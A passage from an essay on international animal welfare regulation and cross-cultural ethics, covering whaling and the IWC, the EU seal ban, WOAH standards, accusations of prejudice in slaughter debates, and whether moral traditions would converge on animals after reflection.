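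The IWC is deadlocked. Changing a catch limit or creating a sanctuary takes three-quarters of the votes, so supporters and opponents of whaling can block each other's proposals. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that at the IWC's meeting in Hobart in September and October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, but the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day. A plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had at several earlier meetings.

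### Indigenous whaling and the Makah

The IWC has a separate category, aboriginal subsistence whaling, for Indigenous peoples who depend on whales for food and culture. It sets catch limits for hunters in Alaska, Greenland and the Russian Far East, and on the Caribbean island of Bequia. Statista counts 1,213 whales reported killed worldwide in 2023. Members killed some of these under objections and reservations or in breach of the rules, and non-members killed others. The remaining 369 presumably came mostly from aboriginal hunts.

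The Makah live at the north-western tip of Washington State. In an 1855 treaty, they gave the United States most of their land but kept the right to hunt whales. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1994, after the eastern Pacific population had recovered, the US government removed it from the endangered species list, and the Makah asked to hunt again. In 1997, the IWC approved a gray whale quota for the United States and Russia to share.

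In May 1999, a Makah crew harpooned a gray whale from a cedar canoe, and a man in a support boat shot it with a heavy rifle. It died in about eight minutes. Opponents had already gone to court, and in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that, despite their treaty, the Makah needed a waiver from the law protecting marine mammals. They applied for one in 2005. In 2007, five Makah men hunted without permission and left a whale that took about ten hours to die. The tribal council condemned them. The government did not grant the waiver until June 2024. It allowed up to 25 whales over ten years, but any hunt still required a permit.

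Conservation is a weak objection to such a small hunt. Scientists estimate that the number of eastern gray whales fell from about 27,000 in 2016 to around 13,000 in 2025. That decline is worrying, but killing 2.5 whales a year would take only about 0.02% of the 2025 population. Critics also doubt that the Makah need whales after going 70 years without them. The Makah can reply that they stopped because other people had overhunted the whales, and that the United States has kept the land it received in return for recognising their right to hunt them.

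Neither reply makes the hunt less painful for the whale, which may take longer to die because aboriginal hunts often use less powerful weapons than commercial ones. The exemption depends on what the hunters are owed and what whaling means to them. Japan has asked why the same reasoning does not cover its old coastal whaling towns, and IWC members have repeatedly refused to give them a quota. The usual answer is that those towns sell their catch, but Greenlanders sell whale meat too. A better answer is that Japanese whalers, unlike the Makah, did not have their land taken by the countries that now make the rules.

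### The European ban on seal products

The European Union could refuse to buy skins from the Canadian seal hunt. Hunters shoot young harp seals on the ice or hit them with a hakapik, a club with a metal spike. They should then check that the skull is crushed and bleed the animal at once. In 2007, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that hunters can kill seals quickly this way but do not always do so.

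In 1983, European governments banned products from white-coated pups, the youngest seals. A 2009 regulation, which took effect in 2010, extended the ban to nearly all seal products. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other Indigenous communities, by-products of small hunts that protect fish stocks, and travellers' personal belongings.

Canada and Norway challenged the EU's ban on seal products at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid a member to favour one country's goods over similar goods from another. The ban exempted products from Inuit hunts. This favoured Greenland, because nearly all its seal products came from such hunts, while most Canadian and Norwegian products did not. WTO rules allow exceptions for measures "necessary to protect public morals", and in May 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that concern for seals could qualify. The European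 Court of Human Rights took a similar view of religious slaughter in 2024.

Canada argued that the EU was inconsistent because it tolerates comparable suffering in its slaughterhouses and in deer hunting. The appeal judges answered that a government may respond more strictly to one moral concern than to a similar one. A country can therefore act on one form of cruelty without first ending all the others, but it can also condemn foreigners while excusing its own farmers.

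The EU still lost, because a moral exception must not produce arbitrary discrimination. The judges found three faults:

- The EU had not explained how the Inuit exemption fitted its concern for seals, since Inuit hunts can cause the same pain. Some hunters use nets under the ice, in which seals suffocate.
- The exemption was so vague that products of commercial hunts might qualify.
- The EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exemption than Inuit in Canada.

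The judges objected to how the EU had designed and applied the exemption, but did not rule out exempting Indigenous peoples. The EU therefore kept the ban and amended the regulation in 2015. It removed the exemption for hunts that protect fish stocks, required Inuit hunts to show due regard for animal welfare, and gave the European Commission power to restrict the Inuit exemption if a hunt became mainly commercial. Official bodies in Nunavut and Canada's Northwest Territories can now certify Inuit products.

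The exemption has done little for Inuit incomes. Their incomes also fell after the 1983 ban, although it did not cover the seals they hunted. Officials estimated that 18 of 20 Inuit villages in the Northwest Territories lost nearly 60% of their income. Few European shoppers can tell Inuit sealskin from any other, and shops would rather stock neither. Inuit hunters mostly kill adult seals, eat the meat and sell the skins to pay for fuel and ammunition, so lower prices hurt them without saving many of those seals. Many Inuit regard the regulation as cultural imperialism, and Inuit organisations asked the EU's courts to annul it but lost.

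In 2024, the European Commission opened a review of the rules and asked for evidence on their effects. Hunters in Sweden and Finland want the exemption for fisheries protection back. They may still shoot some of the grey seals that raid nets, but cannot sell the skins or meat, so carcasses go to waste. Restoring the exemption would reduce this waste, but would also give people a financial reason to shoot more seals and weaken the EU's claim that it objects to the trade on moral grounds.

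### Voluntary standards for farm animals

No treaty or trade ban covers the living conditions of most farm animals. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is the welfare chapters in the code of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Governments founded WOAH in 1924 to fight animal diseases. In 2005 it adopted its first welfare standards, which covered transport, slaughter and killing to control disease. It added chapters on beef cattle, chickens raised for meat, dairy cattle and pigs between 2012 and 2018.

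A small group of experts usually writes the first draft of a chapter. A commission of specialists revises it and sends it to the more than 180 member countries for comments, often several times over two years or more. The countries' delegates, mostly their chief vets, then decide whether to adopt it at the annual assembly in May. Each country has one vote, and a two-thirds majority is enough, but the organisation tries to reach consensus.

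The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) publishes its animal welfare chapters as recommendations and cannot punish a country that ignores them. Its disease standards have more force, because a WTO member that sets stricter health rules for imports than those standards must justify them scientifically. The WTO agreement that imposes this duty does not cover welfare.

Countries failed to agree on a chapter about laying hens. Early drafts recommended that farms give hens nests, perches and places to forage and bathe in dust. After countries and producers that rely on cages objected, later drafts described these as only desirable. The EU, which had banned bare cages from 2012, was among those that found the result too weak. In May 2021, the draft failed to win enough votes, so hens, the most numerous farm animals kept for their produce, still had no chapter of their own.

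The two sides disagreed partly about how to measure welfare. Cage producers preferred to judge a farm by results such as deaths, injuries and feather loss, and a well-run cage farm can do better on these than a badly run barn. Opponents replied that even a healthy hen can never bathe in dust in a bare cage, so counting only injuries misses much of what matters to her. The opponents' argument fits better with WOAH's five freedoms, which include normal behaviour.

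A voluntary standard can become binding if a government writes it into law. In 2011, Australian television showed workers in Indonesian slaughterhouses beating cattle from Australia. Australia suspended the trade, then let exporters resume only if they could trace their animals to slaughterhouses that met WOAH's recommendations. Because those recommendations allow slaughter without stunning, they were acceptable to Muslim countries that would have rejected European rules, though they give animals less protection.

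### The spread of national laws and Article 13

Most legal protection for animals is national. In 1822, Britain made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly, and in 1850 France banned the public abuse of domestic animals. British officials took similar laws to the colonies. Pakistan still relies on an anti-cruelty act of 1890, while India replaced its version in 1960. Japan passed a national law in 1973, followed by South Korea in 1991, the Philippines and Taiwan in 1998, and Thailand in 2014. Mexico also has a new national law.

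Counting laws overstates how much protection animals have. The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food, and many American states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws. World Animal Protection, a campaign group, graded 50 countries' laws from A to G in 2020 and gave no country an A.

China is the largest gap in legal protection for farm animals. It keeps around half of the world's pigs but has no general law against cruelty to farm animals or pets. In 2009, legal scholars led by Chang Jiwen published a draft animal protection law. Many critics said the country should look after poor people first, so the scholars narrowed the proposal to cruelty, but the legislature never adopted it. China does have rules on wildlife and laboratory animals, and its industry bodies have published voluntary welfare standards for farms. It also belongs to WOAH, so foreign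 governments and companies can cite WOAH welfare standards that Chinese officials helped to approve.

The EU has gone furthest in making welfare rules binding across borders. Countries that join must adopt its farm animal laws, so Poland and Romania had to accept its limits on cages. Animal welfare entered EU treaty law through a protocol signed in 1997 and has been in Article 13 since 2009. The article recognises animals as sentient and requires the EU and its members to "pay full regard" to their welfare in agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market, research and space policy.

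The same sentence requires them to respect national laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Spain can cite it to defend bullfighting, and France can cite it to defend foie gras, which a 2006 French law declares part of the country's protected heritage. The duty to pay full regard to welfare is also only a duty to consider it, so a minister who has studied the suffering of force-fed geese and still allows force-feeding may have complied.

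Article 13 does more to protect a country's customs from EU law than to protect a minority's customs from domestic law. In the Flemish slaughter case, the EU's judges treated animal welfare as a reason to allow a ban that Flanders itself had chosen. Article 13 would likewise give Spain's bullfighters little help if the Spanish parliament abolished bullfighting.

### What each instrument changed

Whaling has fallen the most. According to Statista, the number of whales killed fell 82%, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023. The moratorium probably caused much of this decline by shutting down several countries' fleets, and it gave depleted species time to recover. But Norway's unused quota suggests that demand would have fallen anyway. Countries that refused to accept the moratorium kept whaling. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to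 EIA UK's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024).

The effect of the EU's seal ban is harder to isolate. Canadian hunters killed about 218,000 harp seals in 2008 and fewer than 100,000 a year over the following decade. The drop began in 2009, before the ban took effect, when buyers were already preparing for it and a recession had cut demand for fur. Russia, once the main customer, closed its market in 2011. European governments could act without Canada's consent, which is the main strength of a trade ban, but Inuit hunters bore part of the cost and had no vote on it.

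A trade ban also works only on goods that cross a border. Norwegians and Japanese eat most of the whales they catch, so a European boycott of whale meat would barely affect them. Iceland's fin whale hunt is more vulnerable to trade limits because it depends on exports. The main wildlife trade treaty forbids commercial trade in fin whales, but Iceland and Japan both hold reservations to that rule, so they can trade with each other. If Japan stopped buying, Hvalur would probably have to stop hunting, whatever Iceland's parliament decides in 2027.

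Of these international rules, WOAH's standards have had the least measurable effect, but they apply to by far the most animals. Their clearest results come from governments and companies that made them a condition of doing business, as Australia did for its cattle. Foreign buyers who insist on a better standard are likely to do more for caged hens in China than the next vote in WOAH's assembly, but China eats most of its own eggs, so few hens would benefit.

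## When campaigns against foreign practices are called racist or imperialist

Some Koreans called foreign criticism of dog meat racist, and many Inuit regard the EU's ban on seal products as cultural imperialism. People who make such accusations may mean several things, each of which needs different evidence: that the critics are selective in what they condemn, that they are hostile to the people concerned, that the burden of reform falls on those with least power, or that outsiders have no right to judge.

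| Charge | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | A critic condemns dog meat and eats pork | The two practices cause similar suffering, and the critic has no relevant reason to treat them differently |
| Hostility | A campaigner uses animal welfare as a pretext for attacking a minority | The campaigner ignores other cruelty, objects to the group's harmless customs, or tolerates the same act by other people |
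| Unequal cost | Inuit hunters lose income because of a European law | People with little say in the decision lose the most from it |
| Standing | A British campaigner tells Chinese people what to eat | Outsiders have used such judgements to dominate the society, or are imposing a rule that its members had no part in making |

A campaign can harm a group without being motivated by hostility toward it. The EU's ban on seal products cost Inuit hunters money even though it exempted their hunts. Legislators hostile to Inuit would hardly have included that exemption.

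### Slaughter bans and antisemitism

Hostility has shaped some animal welfare laws. In the early 1890s, Swiss animal protection societies, most of them in German-speaking areas, collected signatures for a constitutional ban on slaughter without stunning. On August 20, 1893, about 60% of voters approved it in Switzerland's first national vote on a citizens' initiative, although parliament had recommended rejecting it. Jews had gained full freedom of worship only in 1874, and antisemites backed the ban to discourage Jewish immigration from eastern Europe. German-speaking cantons mostly voted for it, and French- and Italian-speaking ones against. This pattern doesn't show how much of the support came from concern for animals and how much from antisemitism, because the animal protection movement and political antisemitism were both stronger in the German-speaking areas. The ban still applies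 to mammals, though Switzerland allows imports of kosher and halal meat.

German animal protection societies had demanded for decades that animals be stunned before slaughter, and Bavaria's parliament voted to require this in 1930. The Nazi government made this national law on April 21, 1933, three weeks after organising a boycott of Jewish shops and two weeks after ordering the dismissal of Jewish civil servants. The law required butchers to stun all warm-blooded animals and did not mention Jews, so it is hard to tell from its wording why the Nazis passed it. In 1940, the propaganda film *Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew") used footage of kosher slaughter to portray Jews as cruel.

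Sincere campaigners can also attract allies with other motives. In June 2011, the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a ban on slaughter without stunning, proposed by the Party for the Animals, which also opposes factory farming. Geert Wilders's anti-Islam party voted for the ban too. The upper house rejected it a year later. Valenta, a scholar who studied the debate, links the pressure on religious minorities to a growing belief that religion is a choice, unlike differences people are born with.

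### Does prejudice explain opposition to halal slaughter?

Researchers can look for hostility toward a group by describing the same act to everyone and changing only who performs it. Hirsch, Verkuyten and Yogeeswaran (2019) did this with 1,225 Dutch adults in *To accept or not to accept*. Participants read about religious schools that admit only believers, a woman kept off a religious board, and a cleric who called gays and lesbians inferior. Some read that the people involved were Muslims, and others read that they were strict Protestants. Participants were less tolerant of Muslims, but this double standard disappeared for acts that raised strong moral concern.

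*Accepting Muslim minority practices* (Sleijpen, Verkuyten and Adelman, 2020) reports two similar experiments on matters such as prayer rooms at work and a speech equating abortion with murder. The results mostly pointed to disapproval of the practice, whichever religious group was involved. *Prejudice and the Acceptance of Muslim Minority Practices* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2020) analyses four large Dutch surveys. One group of respondents liked Muslims and accepted their practices, and another disliked both. Two other groups rejected some or most of the practices without necessarily showing prejudice, one apparently because of anti-Muslim feeling and the other more on principle.

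None of these studies asked about slaughter. The results of Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people who think cutting a conscious animal's throat is seriously wrong would object whoever did it, but their study was about schools and sermons, so applying it to slaughter is a large extrapolation. *The Different Faces of Social Tolerance* did ask 411 Dutch people about ritual slaughter by Muslims, but combined their answers with those about headscarves and new mosques. People who objected to one of the three tended to object to the others, which suggests that views about Islam, or about religion in general, influence what people think of halal slaughter. A better study would ask the same people about halal slaughter, kosher slaughter, hunting and the gassing of pigs.

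People who are more prejudiced against other people usually care less about animals. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* reports that people's general level of prejudice predicts their attitudes and behaviour towards animal exploitation. This finding is a reason to doubt the motives of someone who dislikes minorities and worries only about sheep slaughtered for halal meat, but it gives no reason to suspect animal advocates as a group of racism.

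### The British dispute

British campaigns against religious slaughter have been both hostile and selective. Islam Channel's *Dog whistle for xenophobia* describes a parliamentary debate on a petition, signed by over 100,000 people, that called slaughter without stunning "barbaric" and incompatible with "our culture and modern-day values". Some MPs blamed the petition on prejudice, and the government refused to ban the practice. Separately, the MP Rupert Lowe proposed a ban on "halal slaughter". This wording fits an attack on Muslims better than concern for animals, because most animals slaughtered for halal meat in Britain are stunned first, while none slaughtered for kosher meat are.

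Ignorance is another possible explanation. *A Review of Legal Regulation of Religious Slaughter in Australia* cites a 2016 study in which most Australians wrongly believed that halal slaughter never allows stunning. The press can encourage such mistakes. Johnston (2016) reported in *Halal meat study press coverage misleading and 'insulting' to Muslims, author claims* that headlines had blamed animal suffering on "Muslim ignorance", although the researchers pointed out that non-Muslims were just as ignorant about slaughter.

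In August 2026, The Skeptic's *The online debate about halal and kosher meat* described an online group opposed to religious slaughter, where many people had stopped buying a vegan drink because it had a kosher certificate. The group insisted it was about "animals, not silly prejudice". The drink contained no animal products, so concern for animals cannot explain the boycott. One online group may not be typical of the campaign. The Skeptic also accepts that there is a legitimate debate about stunning.

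A month later, *The campaign to ban kosher and halal slaughter* (Markham, 2026), a *Jewish Chronicle* article by a Jewish vegan, attacked that campaign. Markham would prefer Jews to accept some form of stunning, but argues that white nationalists now lead the campaign and want to drive out anyone who is not white and Christian. Markham also criticises animal rights activists for staying silent. The article offers little evidence about what ordinary supporters of a ban believe, and vets were asking for a ban long before this campaign.

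Markham makes a stronger point in mocking campaigners who eat bacon from gassed pigs. British slaughterhouses gas roughly nine million pigs a year, about three times the number of sheep they kill without stunning, and a gassed pig can suffer for as long as an unstunned sheep. Anyone whose main concern is suffering at slaughter should campaign at least as hard for the pigs.

### Four views of culture and animals

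Paula Casal's 2003 article *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?* takes its title from an essay by the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who argued that protecting minority cultures can harm the women in them. Casal makes a similar case about animals and opposes cultural and religious exemptions from animal welfare laws. She opens with cruel Spanish traditions, so she is not only criticising immigrants. Her case is strongest where the law forbids everyone else to cause the same pain. It is weaker where the majority's farms legally cause similar pain, because an exemption then gives the minority no more freedom to hurt animals than farmers already have.

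The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka agrees that tradition is no excuse, since slavery was traditional too, but in *Realigning Multiculturalism and Animal Rights* he asks whether majorities hold minorities to standards that they do not apply to themselves. He accepts that reformers cannot tackle every cruelty at once and objects only when prejudice affects their choice. He argues that European colonisers treated kindness to animals as a test of civilisation, assumed that other peoples were uncivilised, and concluded that those peoples must be cruel, without impartially comparing their practices with the colonisers' own, such as fox hunting. He suggests that advocates concentrate on zoos, animal experiments and farming, where most of the harm occurs and where criticism is least likely to hurt minorities. This is sensible advice on priorities, but it does not help animals that suffer in minority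 practices.

Even campaigns aimed at everyone can cause resentment. Kymlicka and Donaldson, quoted in Direct Action Everywhere's *Why race matters even to animal rights activists* (2014), warn that promoting a vegan lifestyle can look like treating white perspectives as normal. Kymlicka's *Human supremacism* (2019) describes animal rights activists as "orphans of the left", whom other social justice movements keep at a distance. One reason is that racists have long compared people to animals, so many anti-racists insist on a sharp distinction between the two.

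Kymlicka replies by citing experiments in which some people read an article about similarities between humans and animals, and others read one about human superiority. Those who read about superiority then showed more prejudice against other groups of people. Reading one article is very different from living through a long campaign, but the result counts against the fear that raising the status of animals lowers that of minorities.

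*Dangerous Crossings* (2015), by the American political scientist Claire Jean Kim, examines disputes over live animal markets in San Francisco's Chinatown, the football player Michael Vick's conviction for dogfighting, and Makah whaling. In the 1990s, activists asked San Francisco to ban the sale of live turtles, frogs, birds and fish for food. Chinatown's leaders objected that the activists had ignored French restaurants and Fisherman's Wharf, a tourist area known for seafood. Kim writes that the activists saw the dispute through an "optic of cruelty" and their opponents through an "optic of racism". She calls each side's dismissal of the other's complaint "mutual disavowal".

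Kim thinks both sides can have a fair complaint, because ideas about race and species reinforce each other. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Colonial Animality*, she describes how English colonists likened Native Americans to wild beasts to justify taking their land. Her approach could make such disputes less bitter, but it does not settle them. San Francisco would still have had to decide whether shops could sell live frogs, even if both sides had listened to each other.

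In *Animals, Colonialism, and the Rule of Law*, the Canadian legal scholar Maneesha Deckha (2025) counts animals among the victims of colonialism. She argues that colonial legal systems made them property, a status that still lets people exploit them on a vast scale. The Indigenous legal scholar Virginia Marshall calls the Australian movement for the rights of nature "a new tool of colonisation" because it would cut Indigenous peoples off from their own laws and duties to care for the land. Deckha responds that animal rights would mainly affect Canadian industries and institutions, and that each Indigenous nation could decide for itself whether to recognise those rights.

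This answer is consistent with Indigenous self-government but hard to reconcile with Deckha's view that animals should have fundamental rights against all humans. If a nation may decline to recognise a seal's right to life, the right does not protect seals from that nation's hunters. Deckha accepts that some tension remains, and argues that animals would very likely refuse to be treated as resources, however respectfully. Such conflicts may be fairly rare. In 3:16 AM's *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, Kymlicka says that advocates for animals and for Indigenous peoples agree on many if not most issues, though the exceptions include hunting and fishing.

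### What remains of the charges

Each of the four charges can show that a campaign is unfair, but none shows that a practice is harmless. A campaigner may dislike Muslims and still be right that a sheep feels the knife. Motives still affect whom to trust with facts and power, and a minority can reasonably ask what hostile campaigners will want to ban next. Campaigners can reduce that fear by asking for rules that name an act instead of a religion. The Nazi law shows that neutral wording is not enough, so the rules should also restrict comparable cruelty by the majority.

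A charge of selectivity cannot by itself justify the practice under attack, because critics could become consistent by condemning more practices or by condemning fewer. In the Korean argument about dogs and pigs, a critic who eats pork could either object to eating pigs too or stop objecting to eating dogs. The charge also has no force against a vegan who objects to eating any animal.

People who say outsiders have no standing to judge a culture often treat it as unanimous and overlook its own critics. Koreans and Chinese people have campaigned against dog meat in their own countries. Muslims also disagree about stunning animals at slaughter. *New study from Animetrics and Kaleem Ahmid* describes a survey in which just under half of the Muslims questioned accepted at least one form of stunning. Of those who rejected it, 86% said that something, such as approval from religious authorities,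 could make them more open to reversible stunning. These opinions may not be firm, since about 61% did not know what stunning involved.

People outside the West are also concerned about slaughter. *Public perception of animal welfare in Iran* reports that 97.8% of participants thought it important for slaughter to cause minimal suffering. Sinclair and colleagues (2023) found a preference for stunning even in some countries where it is not widespread.

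Local critics do not always want foreign help, however, because it can provoke resentment, as it did in South Korea. A government that bans imports of another society's goods also needs a stronger justification than a foreigner who only argues against a practice, because the ban takes part of the decision away from that society.

The charge of unequal cost is the strongest, because none of these replies answers it. Even if critics are sincere and consistent, and many local people agree with them, a ban can still take away the livelihood of people who had no vote on it. Reformers can reduce this unfairness by paying part of the cost, as South Korea did when it compensated dog farmers. They can also start with businesses that can afford to change. A large egg company is a better first target than an Inuit hunter, partly because its practices affect far more animals.

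## Would moral traditions agree on animals after reflection?

Even if a campaign against a foreign practice is fair and consistent, many people may reject its view of animals. Some may have the facts wrong or never have thought hard about the question. Convergence under reflection is the agreement that people of different traditions would reach if they were better informed and reasoned well. Philosophers disagree about whether to expect it, and one of their standard examples is how Hopi children played with birds.

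### Brandt and the Hopi birds

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether societies would still disagree about right and wrong if they held the same factual beliefs. Anthropologists' reports seldom helped, because they recorded which acts people condemned but not what those people believed about the acts. So Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona himself and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

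The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes Brandt's best-known case. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this", one informant told him. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi accepted something that would disturb many other Americans, but his informants did not think animals were incapable of pain or that a bird would be rewarded after death. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

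In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt (1967) calls a disagreement fundamental if it would remain even when both sides agreed completely about the nature of what they were judging. He contrasts this with disagreement over a society whose members kill their ageing parents because they think the parents need it for their welfare in the afterlife. Outsiders may be horrified but still share the principle that children should do what is best for their parents in the long run, and disagree only about the afterlife.

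The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams challenged Brandt's conclusion in 1997, arguing that actions and words get their meaning from their cultural setting, so an outsider can't be sure that he and his informants are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that if interviews can't establish that two peoples disagree, they can't establish that the two agree either.

Her other objections are stronger. According to Feleppa (2000), in *Book Review*, she complains that anthropologists generalise from a few informants, treat a culture as sealed and uniform, and compare it with a "western" view that is just as varied. The Penn Museum's *Birds Feathers and Hopi Ceremonialism* reports that each Hopi clan, village and mesa has its own traditions, and that only certain elders and priests know the full meaning of a ceremony. The Christian Science Monitor's *Extending the circle* describes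 the Hopi as revering the animals with which they have a particular relationship. The American side of Brandt's comparison was no more uniform, since many American boys in the 1950s shot songbirds with air guns.

Not objecting to something is also different from approving of it. Parents tolerate a lot of behavior from their children that they would not defend as right. Brandt's case shows that people can know a bird feels pain and still not mind much, but a children's game is weak evidence of a basic moral difference between two peoples.

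### How to tell a fundamental disagreement from a factual one

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, who side with Brandt, tried in 2008 to test such cases more carefully. They consider "defusing explanations", which attribute a moral disagreement to some fault in the people who disagree or in their circumstances. The people may have different factual beliefs, be protecting their own interests, or be reasoning badly. If none of these explains the disagreement, it is probably fundamental.

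Doris and Plakias's main example is a study in which researchers sent letters to employers across the United States from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Other employers received a letter from an applicant who had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike. Doris and Plakias doubt that southerners and northerners disagree about any relevant fact, such as what counts as an insult. Critics answer that the replies may show only that southerners disapprove of such violence less strongly.

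These tests give an odd result for animals, because much religious disagreement about them counts as factual. Whether God allowed Noah's family to eat meat is a question of fact in this sense, and so is whether a sheep was one's mother in a past life. Such disagreements are then not fundamental, but they are no easier to settle, because nobody can test claims about rebirth by experiment.

The test for self-interest is even less useful. Doris and Plakias count people as impartial if they would apply the same judgement to everyone in a relevantly similar position. But people who eat pork and people who refuse to for the pig's sake disagree about whether a pig is in a relevantly similar position to a human, so the test can't be applied without first settling that disagreement. If impartiality means ignoring species, pork-eaters fail by definition, and if it covers only humans, almost everyone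 passes.

Vivid awareness is a more promising test. In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt considers the idea that a person's moral judgement is mistaken if they would not make it when impartial and "vividly informed about all the relevant facts". His Hopi informants knew that birds feel pain, but a person can know this without picturing it. The same applies to meat-eaters who play down animals' minds when reminded that meat involves suffering. Moody-Adams, writing about slavery, borrows Aquinas's phrase "affected ignorance" for people who choose not to learn about a wrong. The phrase also fits shoppers who would rather not know how hens live.

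Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, argues that Doris and Plakias overlook the possibility that people disagree because most moral judgements are quick intuitions they have never examined. Some people cannot give any reason for theirs. Disagreement between such judgements reveals little about what people would conclude after careful thought. This is a good reply to evidence from surveys and children's games, but it is weaker against rabbis, monks and Islamic jurists, who have reflected on animals for many centuries and still disagree. However, they have mostly reasoned from their own scriptures and argued with people who accept the same ones, so they have not tested their views in ideal conditions either.

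### Three kinds of agreement

People can agree about animals in several ways, some much more demanding than others. The American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. A rabbi might oppose caging hens because Jewish law forbids needless pain, an imam because Muhammad condemned a woman who locked up a cat and let it starve, and an atheist because hens suffer. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a democracy, not about animals. He also required each group to support the rule out of conviction, not as a truce it would break once it was strong enough.

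The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people might come to hold largely the same moral beliefs if everyone knew the facts and nothing distorted their reasoning. One of his reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), was that people have pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time. He thought religion had held back ethics much as it once held back science.

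That hope is awkward for religious traditions. If Jains and Muslims came to agree because Jains had stopped believing in karma and Muslims had stopped believing in the Qur'an, they would have left their traditions, and the traditions themselves would still disagree.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a future AI far more capable than humans. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that agreed, rather than on a list of moral rules from its makers. To explain the idea, Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

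Yudkowsky suggests that under coherent extrapolated volition, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%. Many meat-eaters are confused in this sense, because they care about animals but avoid thinking about slaughter. This could give a committed vegetarian minority an advantage over them, but not over a Muslim who sacrifices a sheep each year because he believes God asks for it, since his wish is also strong and clear.

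Yudkowsky also thinks ruling out a narrow range of futures takes less agreement than steering towards one. A ban on tormenting animals for fun would rule out very little of what people might want to do, while a ban on all use of animals would rule out nearly every way of life that humans have had. The scheme is also based only on human wishes, so a hen's interests count only as far as humans would come to care about them.

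### Three possible endpoints

People who expect traditions to agree about animals may have any of three outcomes in mind:

- **No needless cruelty:** people may use and kill animals but may not make them suffer without a good reason.
- **No killing for food:** people who can eat well without meat stop killing animals for it, but may still keep sheep for wool or hens for eggs.
- **No use at all:** people also give up milk, eggs, wool, animal labour and experiments.

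The table shows whether each outcome follows from the main premises of six traditions. Followers do not always act as those premises imply.

| Premise | No needless cruelty | No killing for food | No use at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain: harming any living being damages the soul | Yes | Yes | Partly: harmful use is wrong, but most Jains accept milk |
| Buddhist: intentional killing is wrong, and all beings deserve compassion | Yes | Yes for the killer; Buddhists dispute whether it applies to the buyer | No: harmless use breaks no precept |
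| Jewish: God permits people to use animals but not to cause needless pain | Yes | Only if the permission to eat meat was a temporary concession | No: the law regulates work animals |
| Christian: animals belong to God, who lets people use them | Yes | Only if killing for food is needless when people have other food | No: clothing and work are legitimate uses |
| Islamic: God made animals serve humans, who must treat them well | Yes | No: the Qur'an permits meat, and Muslims sacrifice animals at Eid al-Adha | No: their uses are among God's gifts |
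| Secular welfare: suffering matters whatever the species | Yes | Not always: an animal can have a good life and a painless death | No: use is acceptable if the animal lives well |

Secular thinkers disagree about killing animals partly because they disagree about what matters in an animal. Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* explains that for utilitarians a dog's pain matters for its own sake, while for Kantians who include animals, the dog itself matters. Someone who cares only about pain has little reason to object to a painless death, apart from the future pleasure the animal loses, while someone who thinks the dog itself matters can object that killing wrongs it. A believer in animal rights such as Tom Regan would answer yes or nearly yes in all three columns.

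### The case for convergence

Every tradition in the table condemns needless cruelty. In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt reports that by the 1960s social scientists had found considerable agreement between societies, including universal disapproval of cruelty. In recent surveys, large majorities in nearly every country studied say animal welfare is important.

This agreement is partly an effect of language, because people rarely call something cruel if they approve of it. The Hopi children's parents could have condemned cruelty and still allowed the game. But the traditions also agree on particular cases. Jewish authorities condemned hunting for pleasure, and Muhammad forbade using live animals as targets. Both rules protect animals from people who hurt them for amusement, and a Buddhist, a Jain or an atheist could accept either.

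Moody-Adams offers a more general reason for optimism. She argues that people can disagree about morality only if they already share many basic moral concepts. A rabbi and a farmer who argue about whether a cage is cruel must roughly agree on what cruelty is. They can reason from that shared concept, though this does not guarantee that they will reach agreement.

The better evidence for an eventual end to killing for food comes from the critics of meat within each tradition. Shabkar in Tibet, Abraham Isaac Kook in Palestine and Andrew Linzey in England had little else in common, but each argued against meat from premises his own tradition already accepted. Masri argued from Islamic premises but objected only to meat from cruelly treated animals. If reflection led people in random directions, it would be surprising for so many to move the same way.

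However, anyone who looks for critics of meat in these traditions will find them, and will find thoughtful defenders too. The Buddha refused to make vegetarianism compulsory. Kook himself opposed making it a duty in his own time. Many Muslims would add that the Qur'an warns believers not to forbid the good things that God has made lawful. The critics show that a tradition's premises allow believers to give up meat, but they don't show that most believers would do so after reflection.

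### The case against

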